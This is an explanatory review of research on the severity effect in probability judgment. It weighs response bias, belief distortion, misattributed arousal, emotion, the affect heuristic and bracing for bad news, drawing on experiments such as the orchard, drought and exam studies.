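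Another task gives better evidence that the forecasters were unaware of the effect. In it, they saw warnings already marked on the grid and turned the likelihoods back into percentages. Someone who knew that forecasters exaggerate the likelihood of severe impacts should have lowered the figure to compensate. The forecasters instead gave higher percentages for severe impacts than for minor ones in the same likelihood row. The effect again varied by country, appearing at every level of likelihood in Indonesia and Vietnam, at the two higher levels in Malaysia and at none in the Philippines. If forecasters both write and read warnings in this way, severity can raise the likelihood twice between the original number and the reader's.

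The forecasters were told the likelihood only as a range, so severity could still have changed what they believed as well as what they reported. In the main study, a low likelihood was either 10–30% or 20–40%, and a high one was either 60–80% or 70–90%. A forecaster who reads "20–40%" may think of a figure near 40% if the flood is severe and near 20% if it is minor. Severity would then have changed her internal estimate, even though she accepted the range. According to Qin (2024), in *Sources of Bias in Naturalistic Decision Making Under Risk*, Lench and colleagues found that even in simple gambling tasks, people's likelihood judgments became open to bias once they heard that the information was open to interpretation.

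The existing data might help distinguish a changed belief from a changed report. British guidance for weather warnings classes 10–30% as very low, 30–50% as low, 50–80% as medium and above 80% as high. The ranges 10–30% and 60–80% each fit inside one category, while 20–40% and 70–90% each cross a boundary. If forecasters know these categories and only their estimate within the range moves, severity should affect which category they choose only when the range crosses a boundary. If severity also affects their choice for the other ranges, they must be adjusting the report as well.

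Other evidence shows that people adjust their reports with the consequences in mind. Weber describes a survey in which most people preferred to receive probabilities as numbers but to give them in words, which are vaguer and harder to prove wrong. In Paul Slovic's 1966 experiment on whether an event's value affects its judged probability, some participants hedged their answers. Such hedging changes the report but can leave the private estimate unchanged.

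### When a probability word is tactful

In *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert tested their explanation based on tact by asking 810 people in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" become deaf and "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each condition, people rated how well 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% matched the probability the doctor had in mind. They then said whether the doctor had used "possibly" because he was unsure or because he wanted to be tactful.

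The best-matching probability was 67% on average for deafness and 59% for insomnia. Most of the difference came from how people understood the word:

| How people understood "possibly" | Share of people, deafness | Best match, deafness | Share of people, insomnia | Best match, insomnia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor was unsure | 40% | 55% | 83% | 57% |
| The doctor was being tactful | 60% | 74% | 17% | 71% |

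If as many people had thought the doctor was being tactful about insomnia as about deafness, the insomnia figure would have risen from 59% to about 65%, closing most of the gap between the two conditions. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both conditions, severity had no effect: the averages were 56% for deafness and 57% for insomnia.

These results are persuasive, but people gave their reasons after they had rated the percentages. Someone who had given deafness a high probability might have decided that the doctor was being tactful because that made sense of her own answer. An experimenter could avoid this by telling people at the start whether the doctor is blunt or tactful.

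If the explanation is right, the patient's internal estimate does rise with severity, and she would bet accordingly. She is treating the doctor's choice of words as evidence, so the rise is not belief distortion. If the doctor was really unsure rather than tactful, she has misunderstood him and her estimate is too high.

The politeness explanation also covers only part of the severity effect. It concerns people who hear a probability, and *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* points out that almost all earlier research had studied hearers. It doesn't explain why the forecasters chose stronger categories for worse impacts, since tactful speakers would choose weaker words for worse news. It also doesn't cover the orchard experiments, because nobody in them had to interpret a tactful word.

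### A formal model of belief distortion

Mayraz (2008), in *Priors and Desires*, gives an economic model in which what people stand to gain or lose changes what they believe. Let B be an event, such as a flood, and A the alternative, that there is no flood. Let p be the probability a person would assign on the evidence alone, and π the probability she actually believes. If b and a are the payoffs to her in the two cases, then

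ln(π(B) / π(A)) = ln(p(B) / p(A)) + ψ(b − a)

The logarithms turn a multiplication of the odds into an addition. The number ψ describes how payoffs affect a person's beliefs. If it is zero, payoffs have no effect. If it is positive, she is an optimist and believes too strongly in whichever outcome would be better for her. If it is negative, she is a pessimist.

Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of a flood in which she would lose 100 units, and ψ is −0.0097. The last term is then −0.0097 × −100, or 0.97, which multiplies the odds of a flood by about 2.6. The odds rise from 0.11 (1 to 9) to about 0.29, a probability of about 23%. The very unsure adviser reached the same figure under the quantile rule, so a listener who hears only "23%" can't tell whether the speaker is a pessimist in Mayraz's sense or is adjusting for the consequences of error.

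The explanations predict different effects of confidence. Under the quantile rule, an adviser who is fairly sure of her 10% estimate should say only 11%. In Mayraz's model her confidence makes no difference, so she would still reach 23%. More information does reduce the distortion in his model, but by moving the probability closer to 0 or 1. Multiplying the odds by 2.6 raises a 50% belief to about 72%, but a 1% belief only to about 2.6%.

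Harris's account also differs from Mayraz's model in predicting no adjustment when nobody can act on the estimate. In Mayraz's model, a pessimist who can do nothing about a flood still overestimates its chance, because she will still suffer if it comes. Harris's studies with and without control therefore favour loss adjustment, though the evidence is limited.

The model is also hard to apply to the orchard because it depends on payoffs to the person who holds the belief, and the participants had nothing to gain or lose if an imaginary child ate a poisoned apple. They could have cared about her anyway, but the model would then raise their estimates only if ψ were negative, and Mayraz thinks most people are optimists.

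The model is still useful for showing how a distorted belief would affect someone's choices. Mayraz uses the example of a picnic. Suppose it is worth 10 units in good weather and −10 in rain, staying at home is worth nothing, and the evidence supports a 40% chance of rain. The picnic is then worth 2 units on average. If a pessimist whose ψ is −0.05 plans to go, rain would leave her 20 units worse off than good weather, so her belief in rain rises to about 64%. The picnic now seems to be worth about −3, and she decides to stay at home. But at home the weather makes no difference to her, so her belief returns to 40% and the picnic looks attractive again, which means she can't stick to either choice. Someone who says "64%" while privately believing 40% would go on the picnic.

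### Using bets and payments to find the private estimate

A private bet could separate belief from report. Suppose an orchard participant has just told the farmer that the chance of a bad apple is 55%. The experimenter then offers her a choice that the farmer will never hear about. She can win £10 if a tree picked at random from the picture is bad, or she can take a lottery with a 52% chance of winning £10. If she believes 55%, she should bet on the tree. If she believes 50% and added five points for safety, she should take the lottery. The experimenter could estimate her private belief by varying the lottery's chance until she has no preference between the two bets.

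Mayraz recommends a similar comparison between bets on uncertain events and bets with known odds. People who dislike risk avoid many bets, even ones they think they will probably win. Comparing two bets with the same prize helps keep that dislike from being mistaken for pessimism.

Bets are also an imperfect measure of belief. Weber cites an experiment by Kirkpatrick and Epstein in which people could know that two urns gave them the same chance of winning and still prefer to draw from one of them. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes how people tend to overestimate small probabilities when asked to judge them, but give rare events too little weight in repeated choices based on experience. So a gap between one person's bet and her stated probability doesn't prove response bias. Comparing groups is more useful. If the poison group states higher probabilities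 than the sour group but bets the same way, severity has probably changed only the report.

Experimenters could also pay people for accuracy. One common method subtracts a penalty equal to the squared distance between the stated probability and what happens, counting the event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. If someone believes the probability is p and states r, she expects a penalty of

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

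The last part doesn't depend on her answer, so she does best by stating exactly what she believes.

Small exaggerations cost participants very little. With £10 at stake, someone who believes 10% and says 23% expects to lose about 17p. Adding three points, roughly the effect in the later orchard studies, costs less than 1p. A participant who felt strongly about warning the farmer might willingly accept that loss. So the severity effect could still be a response bias even if it persisted with such a payment.

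If the effect disappeared, that would also be hard to interpret. When people are paid for accuracy, they lose money by guessing too high, so those who unknowingly adjust their internal estimates to the consequences of error might adjust them less. The experimenter could reduce this problem by showing the picture, removing it, and only then announcing the payment. People would already have formed an estimate, though they could still revise it from memory.

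Money can also affect what people expect to happen. In 1965, Pruitt and Hoge showed participants a sequence of flashes from two lights and asked how likely a particular light was to flash next. If it did, participants would gain or lose up to 50 cents. They gave lower probabilities when they stood to lose money, the reverse of a severity effect. Harris suggests they may have reasonably doubted that an experimenter would make them leave with a loss. Because the payments depended on which light flashed, the study did not test the effect of paying for accuracy.

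### Separating judged likelihood from the threshold for action

Signal-detection models use people's decisions as well as their stated probabilities. In these models, a person's impression of how likely an event is varies somewhat from one occasion to the next, and she takes precautions when that impression is above some threshold. She may take more precautions because the event seems more likely to her or because she has lowered her threshold. If researchers record her likelihood ratings and her decisions, they can calculate the threshold that best fits the decisions.

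Qin used this method in an experiment with 157 people. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a forecast giving the probability of a drought, rated how likely they thought it was, and decided whether to pay for protection. Qin gave them a cash bonus based on the points they had left at the end. The cost of protection relative to the loss from a drought differed between three groups, so paying made sense above a 25% chance of drought in one group, 50% in another and 75% in the third.

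| Protection worthwhile above | Cost of missing a drought, relative to needless protection | Average likelihood rating | Threshold calculated from decisions | Threshold people said they used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 times | 37% | 35% | 44% |
| 50% | equal | 39% | 48% | 52% |
| 75% | one third | 38% | 58% | 59% |

The second column is calculated from the break-even points. Between the first and last groups, the relative cost of missing a drought fell by a factor of nine. People's decisions changed a good deal, though their thresholds stayed closer to 50% than they should have. Their likelihood ratings barely changed, and the differences between groups were not significant. The average chance of drought was 36% in all three groups. So when these participants could express the costs of error in a decision, they kept those costs out of their stated probabilities.

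They were also fairly aware of the thresholds they used. Of the 157, 93% said they had used one, and in two of the groups the reported thresholds were close to those Qin calculated. In the group where protection was cheapest, the reported threshold was about ten points higher than the calculated one.

This is probably the best evidence here that people can respond to the consequences of error without changing their beliefs, but the experiment gave them little reason to change them. The forecast was a single reliable probability, and loss adjustment should be small when people are sure of the probability. The losses were points in a game, and no version of the drought was terrible. Qin also paid for good decisions rather than accurate ratings.

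A likelihood rating is a report, which limits what the method can show about private beliefs. Suppose someone takes precautions when she privately thinks the chance of harm is above 25%, but adds ten percentage points whenever she states a likelihood. Her calculated threshold will be 35%, so she will seem to need more convincing than she does.

An orchard experiment could distinguish the two explanations by asking participants to state the chance of a bad apple and then bet privately on the picture, with the same prizes in the poison and sour versions. Belief distortion would raise both the stated chance and the willingness to bet on a bad tree, so the calculated threshold for betting would not change. Response bias would raise only the stated chance, so the threshold would seem to rise. The prizes would have to be the same because a worse outcome is a good reason to take more precautions,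 whatever its probability. If participants chose whether to fence the orchard instead of betting, more fences in the poison group would not show that anyone thought a bad apple was more likely.

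## Arousal mistaken for a sign of likelihood

A person could also overestimate the chance of a disaster without considering the consequences of an error. Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposes that people mistake excitement about an outcome for a sign that it is likely. Someone who could lose $5 on a die roll becomes tense and alert, a state psychologists call arousal. The stake causes all of the arousal, but she attributes some of it to the loss being likely, so she raises her estimate of its probability. Vosgerau calls this the stake-likelihood effect.

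Worry carries some information about likelihood, because people worry more about a fine that will probably arrive than about one that probably won't. But a person who infers likelihood from her arousal will overestimate it if she underestimates her stake. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose her arousal equals her stake multiplied by how likely the outcome seems to her. A stake of 50 and a chance of 10% produce 5 units of arousal. If she thinks her stake is only 40, she will attribute the 5 units to a chance of 12.5% and come to believe that figure.

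The higher figure therefore reflects a distorted belief. The person giving it has nobody to warn, is not adjusting her answer, and would bet on it. The effect also does not depend on whether anyone can act on the estimate, whereas Harris's version of loss adjustment predicts no effect if nobody can.

The account also predicts that very good outcomes should seem too likely, since the chance of a prize is exciting too. Arousal from an unrelated source should also raise estimates. If coffee added one unit in the example and the person didn't notice, she would have 6 units to explain and her estimate would rise again. But her estimate should fall if she mistakenly attributed some of the arousal from the stake to coffee. If she attributed one of the original 5 units to coffee, she would have 4 left to explain, and with a stake of 40, her estimate would return to 10%.

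Psychologists have long used false explanations of this kind to study emotion. *A Bayesian Drift-Diffusion Model of Schachter-Singer's Two Factor Theory of Emotion* (2024) describes a 1969 experiment in which Ross and colleagues played a loud noise to 40 people who were expecting an electric shock. They told one group that the noise could cause trembling and palpitations, which are symptoms of fear, and told the other that it could cause numbness, dizziness and headaches. Everyone then had three minutes to divide between a puzzle that would earn money and a puzzle that would prevent the shock. People in the first group, who could blame the noise for their trembling, were less afraid of the shock.

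Vosgerau cites a 1983 review by Rainer Reisenzein as evidence that people misattribute arousal in many kinds of judgment. Reisenzein found good support for the idea that arousal from an unrelated source can strengthen an emotion. But he thought the evidence for the prediction relevant here, that people feel less emotion when they attribute their arousal to a neutral source, was open to other interpretations.

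### Vosgerau's four studies

Earlier researchers studying wishful thinking often asked people to guess what would happen, but Vosgerau objects that guesses are a poor measure of belief. In a 1955 experiment by Crandall, Solomon and Kellaway, people who knew that seven cards in a pack of ten were winners guessed a win on 89% of draws. This need not mean they were optimistic about their chances, because always guessing a win would have been right on 70% of draws, while guessing a win 89% of the time is right on only about 66%. Vosgerau therefore asked for probabilities in his own studies, which he describes in a conference abstract, *Arousal and Subjective Probabilities* (2010).

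He also asked half the participants in each study for the chance that the event would not happen, which helps separate the explanations. If someone exaggerates the chance of a loss to be safe, she should understate the chance of avoiding it. If arousal makes whatever she is thinking about seem more likely, both estimates should rise.

Study 1 varied arousal without giving anyone a stake in the outcome. Participants answered questions such as how likely the New York Yankees were to win the World Series, on either pink or grey paper. The pink paper was meant to be more arousing. People who answered on it gave higher probabilities both for winning and for not winning.

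In Study 2, participants won $5 if at least one three came up in four rolls of a die, which has a chance of about 52%. Half of them rated their arousal before judging the likelihood, and half afterwards. People reported more arousal when they rated it first, and gave higher likelihoods when they judged those first. Vosgerau argues that rating their arousal made people notice where it came from, so they stopped treating it as a sign of likelihood. But the same results would appear if people gave higher numbers to whichever question came first.

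Study 3 is the most useful for the severity effect because it included a loss. Participants judged the chance that a computer rolling a die four times would, or would not, roll exactly two sixes. One group would win a shot glass if exactly two sixes came up, a second group would lose a glass they already had, and a third had nothing at stake. Participants earned $1 if their estimate was close enough to the true probability, which is 11.6% for exactly two sixes and 88.4% for any other result.

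In Study 4, German football fans imagined that they were going to watch their team, Stuttgart, either live or on tape, and judged how likely it was to win or draw, or to lose. In Vosgerau's earlier research, people found the prospect of watching a live match more exciting than a taped one.

| Outcome judged | For the participant | No stake, or taped match | Stake, or live match | Rise in points |
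|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sixes, which win the glass | good | 13.4% | 19.8% | 6.3 |
| Not two sixes, so she keeps the glass | good | 55.8% | 61.8% | 6.0 |
| Stuttgart wins or draws | good | 52.4% | 58.5% | 6.1 |
| Two sixes, which lose the glass | bad | 13.4% | 38.9% | 25.5 |
| Not two sixes, so she wins no glass | bad | 55.8% | 72.3% | 16.5 |
| Stuttgart loses | bad | 51.4% | 67.9% | 16.6 |

Every estimate rose, as Vosgerau predicted. But the rises, calculated here from his averages, were much larger for bad outcomes than for good ones. The difference remains when they are measured in odds, which at least doubled for each bad outcome and rose by 28% to 59% for the good ones.

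Arousal alone doesn't explain this. People who could win the glass had the same stake whichever question they answered, so they should have been about equally excited. Yet the stake raised estimates of the probability of winning by about 6 points and of not winning by more than 16. Thinking about the bad result may be more arousing in itself, the difference may be partly due to chance, or bad outcomes may have raised estimates for some further reason.

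The average answers to opposite questions also don't add up to 100%, as they should. Among people with nothing at stake, the average estimates for rolling two sixes and for rolling anything else add up to only 69%. They greatly underestimated the chance of not rolling two sixes, so when a stake raised that estimate, it made people more accurate. In the football study, the two averages add up to 104% for the taped match and 126% for the live one.

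These totals make it harder to say what has changed in people's beliefs, because nobody can consistently believe that an event and its absence have both become more likely. If Vosgerau is right, people estimate the chance of whichever outcome the question names, and arousal raises that estimate, so they aren't reporting a single distorted probability they already hold. This would still be belief distortion, but its direction would depend on the wording of the question. A person worried about a flood would overestimate the chance of a flood if asked about flooding, and the chance of staying dry if asked about staying dry.

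Study 3 would otherwise be good evidence that participants' beliefs changed, because an exaggerated answer could not protect anyone and could cost a participant the dollar. Study 4 is weaker evidence because live and taped matches differ in more than excitement. A taped match is already over, and people may think differently about a result that is settled but unknown to them.

### The failed replications

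Laura de Molière and Adam Harris tested the idea again in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis* (2016). They tried both direct replication, which follows the original procedure as closely as possible with new participants, and conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a different procedure. Neither reproduced Vosgerau's results. They then combined studies in a Bayesian meta-analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the results, and it favoured the hypothesis of no effect.

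This is stronger evidence than a series of non-significant results, which might only mean that each study had too few participants. A Bayesian comparison can show that the data are more consistent with no effect than with an effect. But the result depends on how large an effect the researchers compare with zero. Data that clearly count against a rise of 16 points may count much less against a rise of three points, the size of the gap in the later orchard studies.

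FORRT's public catalogue of replications lists *How prevalent is wishful thinking?* with this as the only attempt to repeat the work. Harris favours the rival loss-adjustment account, but the result also convinced Vosgerau, who had proposed the arousal explanation. In his curriculum vitae, he writes under the 2010 article, "I no longer believe that misattribution of arousal can explain" the effect. His agreement makes it less likely that the replications failed because of an obvious mistake in how they were run.

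The failure removes the main evidence for this explanation of the severity effect, but it doesn't prove that arousal never influences a probability estimate. If people gave the same answers on pink paper as on grey, for example, pink paper may simply not excite them. But in that case, Study 1 would not have shown that arousal raises estimates.

The severity effect doesn't depend on Vosgerau's results. Harris had already found it in the orchard study, and *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, published after the failed replications, reported it again with the dice and container stories. The same paper cites the failure to replicate Vosgerau's results for positive outcomes. Positive outcomes best distinguish his account from one that applies only to harm, and they showed the smaller rises in his own data.

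Attention could produce a similar pattern without arousal. *What Can Attention Teach Us about Optimism?* (Harris, 2017) starts from reading research in which people recognise both pleasant and unpleasant words faster than neutral ones. If people also pay more attention to good and bad events than to neutral ones, they might overestimate the likelihood of both. Harris notes that some researchers find the advantage only for unpleasant words. In that case, estimates should rise only for bad events.

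*Predicting World Cup Results* gives some evidence for the role of attention. Maya Bar-Hillel, David Budescu and Moty Amar promised people money if a randomly chosen football team won its next match. Participants gave their team a better chance of winning than people who would be paid if its opponent won. In a follow-up, the researchers drew attention to one team without offering money, and people again judged that team more likely to win. The effect apparently did not require money, though money might have strengthened it.

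However, attention doesn't easily explain why Vosgerau's participants also gave higher probabilities that an event would not happen. Drawing attention to two sixes should make any other result seem less likely, unless the question itself draws attention to the other results. The replications failed, so this pattern may not be real.

### When arousal lowers confidence

Even if people treat arousal as information, it doesn't necessarily make the outcome they have in mind seem more likely. Savitsky, Medvec and colleagues (1998) studied in *What, Me Worry?* why people become less confident as a test or performance approaches. They suggest that the body prepares for the task and people mistake this arousal for doubt. In two experiments, they encouraged some participants to blame their arousal on "subliminal noise", a supposed sound too faint to hear. Those participants were more confident in their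 ability than participants who had no such explanation.

People's confidence increased when they were given a false explanation for their tension, which suggests that they had been using the tension to judge how well they would do. If low confidence had merely caused the tension, the explanation should have left their confidence unchanged.

A simple version of Vosgerau's account predicts the opposite. Someone about to take a test has a stake in doing well, so her excitement should make success seem more likely, and blaming that excitement on a noise should make her less confident. The two accounts can be reconciled if people who are about to be tested think mainly about failing. Vosgerau allows for this, since he says people can be optimistic or pessimistic depending on whether they focus on success or failure. But researchers would then have to find out what people were focusing on before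 seeing their estimates, because otherwise they could explain either a rise or a fall afterwards.

People may also interpret their arousal differently depending on the situation. Before an exam, a racing heart looks like nerves, which most people have learned to associate with being badly prepared. Someone watching a die has no performance to worry about, and her arousal isn't evidence of her skill. Savitsky and colleagues also measured confidence in an ability, not the probability of an external event, so their result doesn't directly contradict a severity effect in the orchard. It does show that the direction in which an estimate will move can't be predicted from arousal alone.

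### Fear and anger

In *Fear, Anger, and Risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner found that fearful people gave more pessimistic estimates of risk and made more cautious choices, while angry people gave more optimistic estimates and took more risks. They found this both in people who were generally fearful or angry and in people they had made afraid or angry. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

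Fear and anger are both unpleasant and can be highly arousing. If people simply took arousal as a sign of likelihood, both emotions should raise estimates. Lerner and Keltner attribute their different effects on estimates to how people see events when they feel each emotion. Frightened people feel uncertain and unable to control what happens, while angry people feel more certain and more in control. *Incidental Emotions and Hedonic Forecasting* also associates fear with uncertainty and anger with certainty.

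In the induction experiments, people's fear or anger came from something unrelated to the risks they judged, whereas in a severity effect the emotion comes from the event itself. Someone who reads about poisoned apples may become frightened for the child or angry with whoever contaminated the pesticide. Lerner and Keltner's results suggest that fear and anger could move her estimate in opposite directions, so an equally severe outcome might produce a smaller effect when somebody is to blame.

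Lerner and colleagues found the contrast again in an experiment with nearly 1,000 Americans, run shortly after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and published in 2003. Participants encouraged to feel angry about the attacks gave lower estimates of future risks than those encouraged to feel afraid. This extends the result to a large national sample and to severe events, but the study came from the same research group and used a source of emotion more relevant to the risks being judged.

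A 2020 meta-analysis by Shelby Wake, Jolie Wormwood and Ajay Satpute found that frightened people tend to take fewer risks and give higher estimates of risk. The estimates matter more for the severity effect. A frightened person may decline a gamble because she thinks a loss is more likely or because losing seems worse to her, and only the first reason involves a change in judged probability.

### The affect heuristic

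People may also judge a hazard by whether they like it, which psychologists call the affect heuristic. People who dislike nuclear power tend to think it is dangerous and of little use, while those who like it tend to think it is safe and useful. But dangerous technologies often survive because they are useful, so there is no general reason to judge riskier technologies less useful.

In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues tested whether changing how beneficial people thought a technology was would change how risky they thought it was, or the reverse. They gave people information about the risks or benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. People who were told that a technology was highly beneficial also judged it less risky, although the information didn't mention risk. The researchers proposed that the information made people like the technology more, and that people then used that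 feeling to judge its risk.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Emir Efendić and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger samples and a stricter analysis. They again found a strong negative relationship between judged risks and benefits across three technologies, so the general pattern, unlike Vosgerau's, has survived a direct test. However, they did not replicate the finding that telling people a technology had few benefits made them think it riskier, even though the less favourable impression should have raised perceived risk.

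Unlike misattributed arousal, the affect heuristic depends on whether a feeling is pleasant. An exciting prize and a frightening loss may be equally arousing, but only the prize is pleasant. The affect heuristic also concerns judgments of "risk", a word that can cover both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Someone who rates nuclear power as riskier after reading about a possible meltdown may have learned only that an accident would be worse than she thought. In the orchard study, Harris asked for the chance of picking a bad apple, which leaves less room for this confusion.

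## Expecting the worst to soften bad news

Bracing is a response to disappointment that might come later. For example, shortly before a medical result arrives, a woman may raise her estimate of the chance of illness even though she has learned nothing new.

### When bracing pays

Bracing for bad news makes sense if people's feelings depend on the difference between the outcome and what they expected. *The highs and lows of expectation in the real world* (University of Miami, 2020) describes a test of this in which researchers texted students about their moods around the time they received exam grades. The gap between the grade and the student's expectation affected mood much more than the grade did.

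A simple model shows when a person would gain by expecting the worst. Let p be the probability of bad news on the evidence, q the probability she comes to expect, and s how bad the outcome would be for her. Good news counts as zero, so she expects −qs on average. Bad news then falls short of her expectation by s(1 − q), and good news exceeds it by qs. Weighting the two by their real probabilities gives

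(1 − p)qs − ps(1 − q) = s(q − p)

So a higher q makes her feel better on average when the news comes, because bad news disappoints her less and good news is a more pleasant surprise.

She pays for this while she waits. Suppose dread costs her dqs for each day of a wait of T days. Suppose also that holding a belief the evidence doesn't support costs her c(q − p)², because she may make worse decisions. She then does best to expect

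q = p + s(1 − dT) / 2c

The table uses invented values of 20% for p, 0.25 for d and 50 for c. The severe illness is ten times as bad as the mild one (s = 10 versus s = 1).

| Time until the news | Best expectation, mild illness | Best expectation, severe illness |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21% | 30% |
| 2 days | 20.5% | 25% |
| 4 days | 20% | 20% |
| 8 days | 19% | 10% |

Bracing helps most when the news is near and the outcome is severe for the person herself. It also helps more when she can do little about the outcome, because a distorted belief then leads to fewer bad decisions and c is small. Harris's version of loss adjustment predicts the opposite effect of control. In the bracing model, hope helps more than bracing when the wait is long, and the severity effect reverses.

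### Other reasons to predict the worst

People also make gloomy predictions for reasons unrelated to disappointment. Sweeny, Carroll and Shepperd (2006), in *Is Optimism Always Best?*, use the example of a woman who finds a lump in her breast. She may assume it is cancer so that a diagnosis won't catch her off guard, which is bracing in the sense used here. She may also assume the worst because the worry will push her to see a doctor. Psychologists call this defensive pessimism, and it is useful only if she can still act. Or she may fear that assuming the best would tempt fate.

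Only some of these motives require a change in belief. A woman who says "it's probably cancer" while privately expecting good news will be just as disappointed by a diagnosis, so to soften the blow she has to actually think cancer is more likely. Defensive pessimism probably requires a change in belief too, because a prediction she doesn't believe is unlikely to worry her. But someone who is afraid of tempting fate only has to avoid sounding hopeful. She need not believe her own prediction, as Carroll, Sweeny and Shepperd (2006) point out in *Forsaking Optimism*, and if she doesn't, her stated probability would reflect response bias.

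People may also want to avoid looking foolish if their hopes turn out to be wrong. This gives them a reason to sound pessimistic in front of others, whatever they believe.

### A medical test and an unexpected bill

Taylor and Shepperd (1998), in *Bracing for the Worst*, told participants about an invented medical condition called TAA deficiency. After learning that 20% of students tested positive for it, participants estimated their own chance of testing positive. Carroll and colleagues report that only those who expected to be tested gave estimates significantly above 20%, and that their estimates rose further as time passed. This happened only when the condition had severe consequences.

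This is the bracing study most like the orchard experiments, because the stated base rate was the same for the severe and mild versions. People might have suspected they were at risk because they were chosen for a test, but that would not explain why severity mattered.

In *Bracing for Loss* (2000), Shepperd, Findley-Klein and colleagues falsely told 78 students that the university had charged 25% of the student body the wrong amount. Some read that the affected students would receive a $78 bill in three weeks, and others that they would receive a $78 refund. Students who were short of money gave higher probabilities of a bill than financially comfortable students did, but the two groups gave similar probabilities of a refund.

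In a second experiment, financial need raised students' estimates for themselves but not for a friend. In a third, with 35 students, the needier half put their chance of a bill at 39% on average and the others at 20%. Needy students were no more pessimistic about other misfortunes, such as a heart attack or divorce. However, when the same 35 students rated the likelihood of a bill on a scale instead of giving a percentage, their ratings were not significantly related to need.

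In the second experiment, 41 students also explained why they had gone above 25%. Of these, 17 chose the answer that they were bracing for the worst, and 14 said the university had made mistakes on their bills before. The answer about bracing for the worst was prewritten and included the theory that unexpected bad news feels worse, so some students may have chosen it because it sounded sensible. A real error had also affected several hundred students on financial aid about two months earlier, which gave poorer students a good reason to expect another.

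Shepperd and colleagues considered the bill beyond the students' control because the university already knew who owed money. But a student on a tight budget could still set $78 aside. If she underestimated the chance of a bill, she might spend the money and be unable to pay, so loss adjustment predicts the same result. The news was also three weeks away, and people are supposed to brace shortly before it arrives. The medical study is therefore better evidence for bracing than the billing study.

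A literature review by Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd concludes that an outcome's severity and how soon people expect news of it mainly affect their estimates of their own risk. This fits bracing, but bracing is a poor explanation of the orchard results because participants there estimated the risk to an imaginary child and had no news about her to expect.

### Do optimists brace too?

In nine studies reported in *Even Optimists Get the Blues*, Kate Sweeny and Angelica Falkenstein tested whether optimists brace for bad news less than other people, as they should if bracing were simply a habit of gloomy people. Jarrett (2017), in *As news approaches, even optimists brace for the worst*, describes two of the studies, in which law students predicted their bar exam results, then did so again one month before and one day before the results were due. In other studies, undergraduates predicted their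 scores on an intelligence or maths test, or how attractive other students would find them. They sometimes expected to find out almost at once and sometimes not at all.

Optimists had higher expectations overall but lowered them as much as pessimists did. Jarrett questions how realistic it is to compare imminent results with results that never arrive, and notes that the findings may not apply to people who aren't students. Still, the comparison is useful because both groups had taken the same test and had the same information about how they had done.

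### Following 625 students through their exams

In *The Causes and Consequences of Drifting Expectations* (2024), William Villano and colleagues followed 625 university chemistry students through the four or five exams of a semester. The students predicted their grade within half an hour of finishing each exam and again two to four days later, just before seeing the grade.

On average, students' second prediction was 2.7 points lower than the first on a 100-point scale. Students lowered their prediction in 43% of cases, left it unchanged in 45% and raised it in 12%. They lowered it most at the first exam of the semester. The best predictor of a drop was disappointment on the previous exam. A grade ten points below expectation predicted an extra drop of about 1.2 points at the next exam. Anxiety before the results also predicted a drop, but much more weakly.

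The researchers then asked students about their moods for up to 12 hours after they saw their grades. In the first hour, students who had lowered their prediction felt less bad than students who had raised it, as long as the grade was no more than about 11 points below the original prediction. After larger disappointments, when people would presumably most want bracing to help, the two groups did not reliably differ. By the last four hours, lowering the prediction seemed to help only students whose grade had beaten their original prediction by at least 13 points.

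Even the brief benefit is uncertain. Students who had lowered their predictions may have felt better than those who had raised them only because raised hopes made disappointment worse. An unsigned online notebook, *Study 1. Expectations shift in anticipation of uncertain outcomes*, appears to contain an earlier analysis of the same project. In that analysis, which uses a different statistical model, students who lowered their predictions reacted more strongly to disappointing grades.

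For each ten points by which a student lowered her prediction, her first prediction for the next exam was also about one point less accurate. Villano and colleagues suggest that bracing makes it harder to learn from surprises. For example, a student who first predicts 85, lowers this to 75 and then gets 75 may not notice that her first prediction was overconfident. But students who are bad at judging their own work might both change their predictions more and make less accurate ones, even if bracing had no effect on learning.

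The notebook also describes a second group of students, who saw the class average before making their second prediction. They lowered their predictions by 4.2 points, compared with 2.6 in the first group, but those in the second group who lowered theirs more were no less accurate on the next exam. This suggests that lowering an expectation for a good reason may not interfere with learning.

### New information and anxiety

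Expectations can fall before a deadline because people have learned more, rather than because they are bracing for bad news. Carroll and colleagues describe a study in which final-year students predicted lower starting salaries as graduation approached, while younger students did not change their predictions. The final-year students had probably learned more about the job market, and their predictions had become more accurate.

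Villano and colleagues think new information is unlikely to explain their results, because it should have raised predictions about as often as it lowered them. This assumes that the first predictions were unbiased. If students start out too hopeful, accurate information will lower their predictions on average. A 1996 exam study by Shepperd, Judith Ouellette and Julie Fernandez is better evidence against that explanation. Students in that study overestimated their scores weeks before the exam but underestimated them as the professor handed the papers back. Better information should have moved their predictions closer to their real scores, not below them.

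People might also use their anxiety as information. A student who notices that she is nervous may conclude that she did badly. Shepperd, Grace and colleagues (2005), in *Anxiety and Outcome Predictions*, tested this with 108 students who drank decaffeinated coffee and took a 40-question test. Afterwards, the experimenter told some of them that the coffee had been strong and might make them tremble or feel anxious, and told the others that it contained no caffeine. Some expected their scores immediately and others in three days. The table gives the average predicted score minus the actual score.

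| What students believed about the coffee | Score expected in three days | Score expected immediately |
|---|---|---|
| No caffeine | 3.0 questions too high | 0.5 too low |
| Strong coffee | 2.5 too high | 2.4 too high |

When students could blame their nerves on the coffee, they no longer lowered their predictions as the results approached. If students lowered their predictions only to avoid disappointment, those who blamed the coffee should have done so too, because a low score would have disappointed them just as much. Shepperd and colleagues conclude that anxiety can be a signal to predict less optimistically. People may need to notice that they are worried about the result before they brace for it.

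The evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared pairs of groups but didn't report a test of whether the coffee story changed the effect of waiting time. Calculating that test from their averages gives a p-value of about .08, which is not significant by the usual standard. The study's result fits the "subliminal noise" experiment by Savitsky and colleagues, which also concerned people's own performance.

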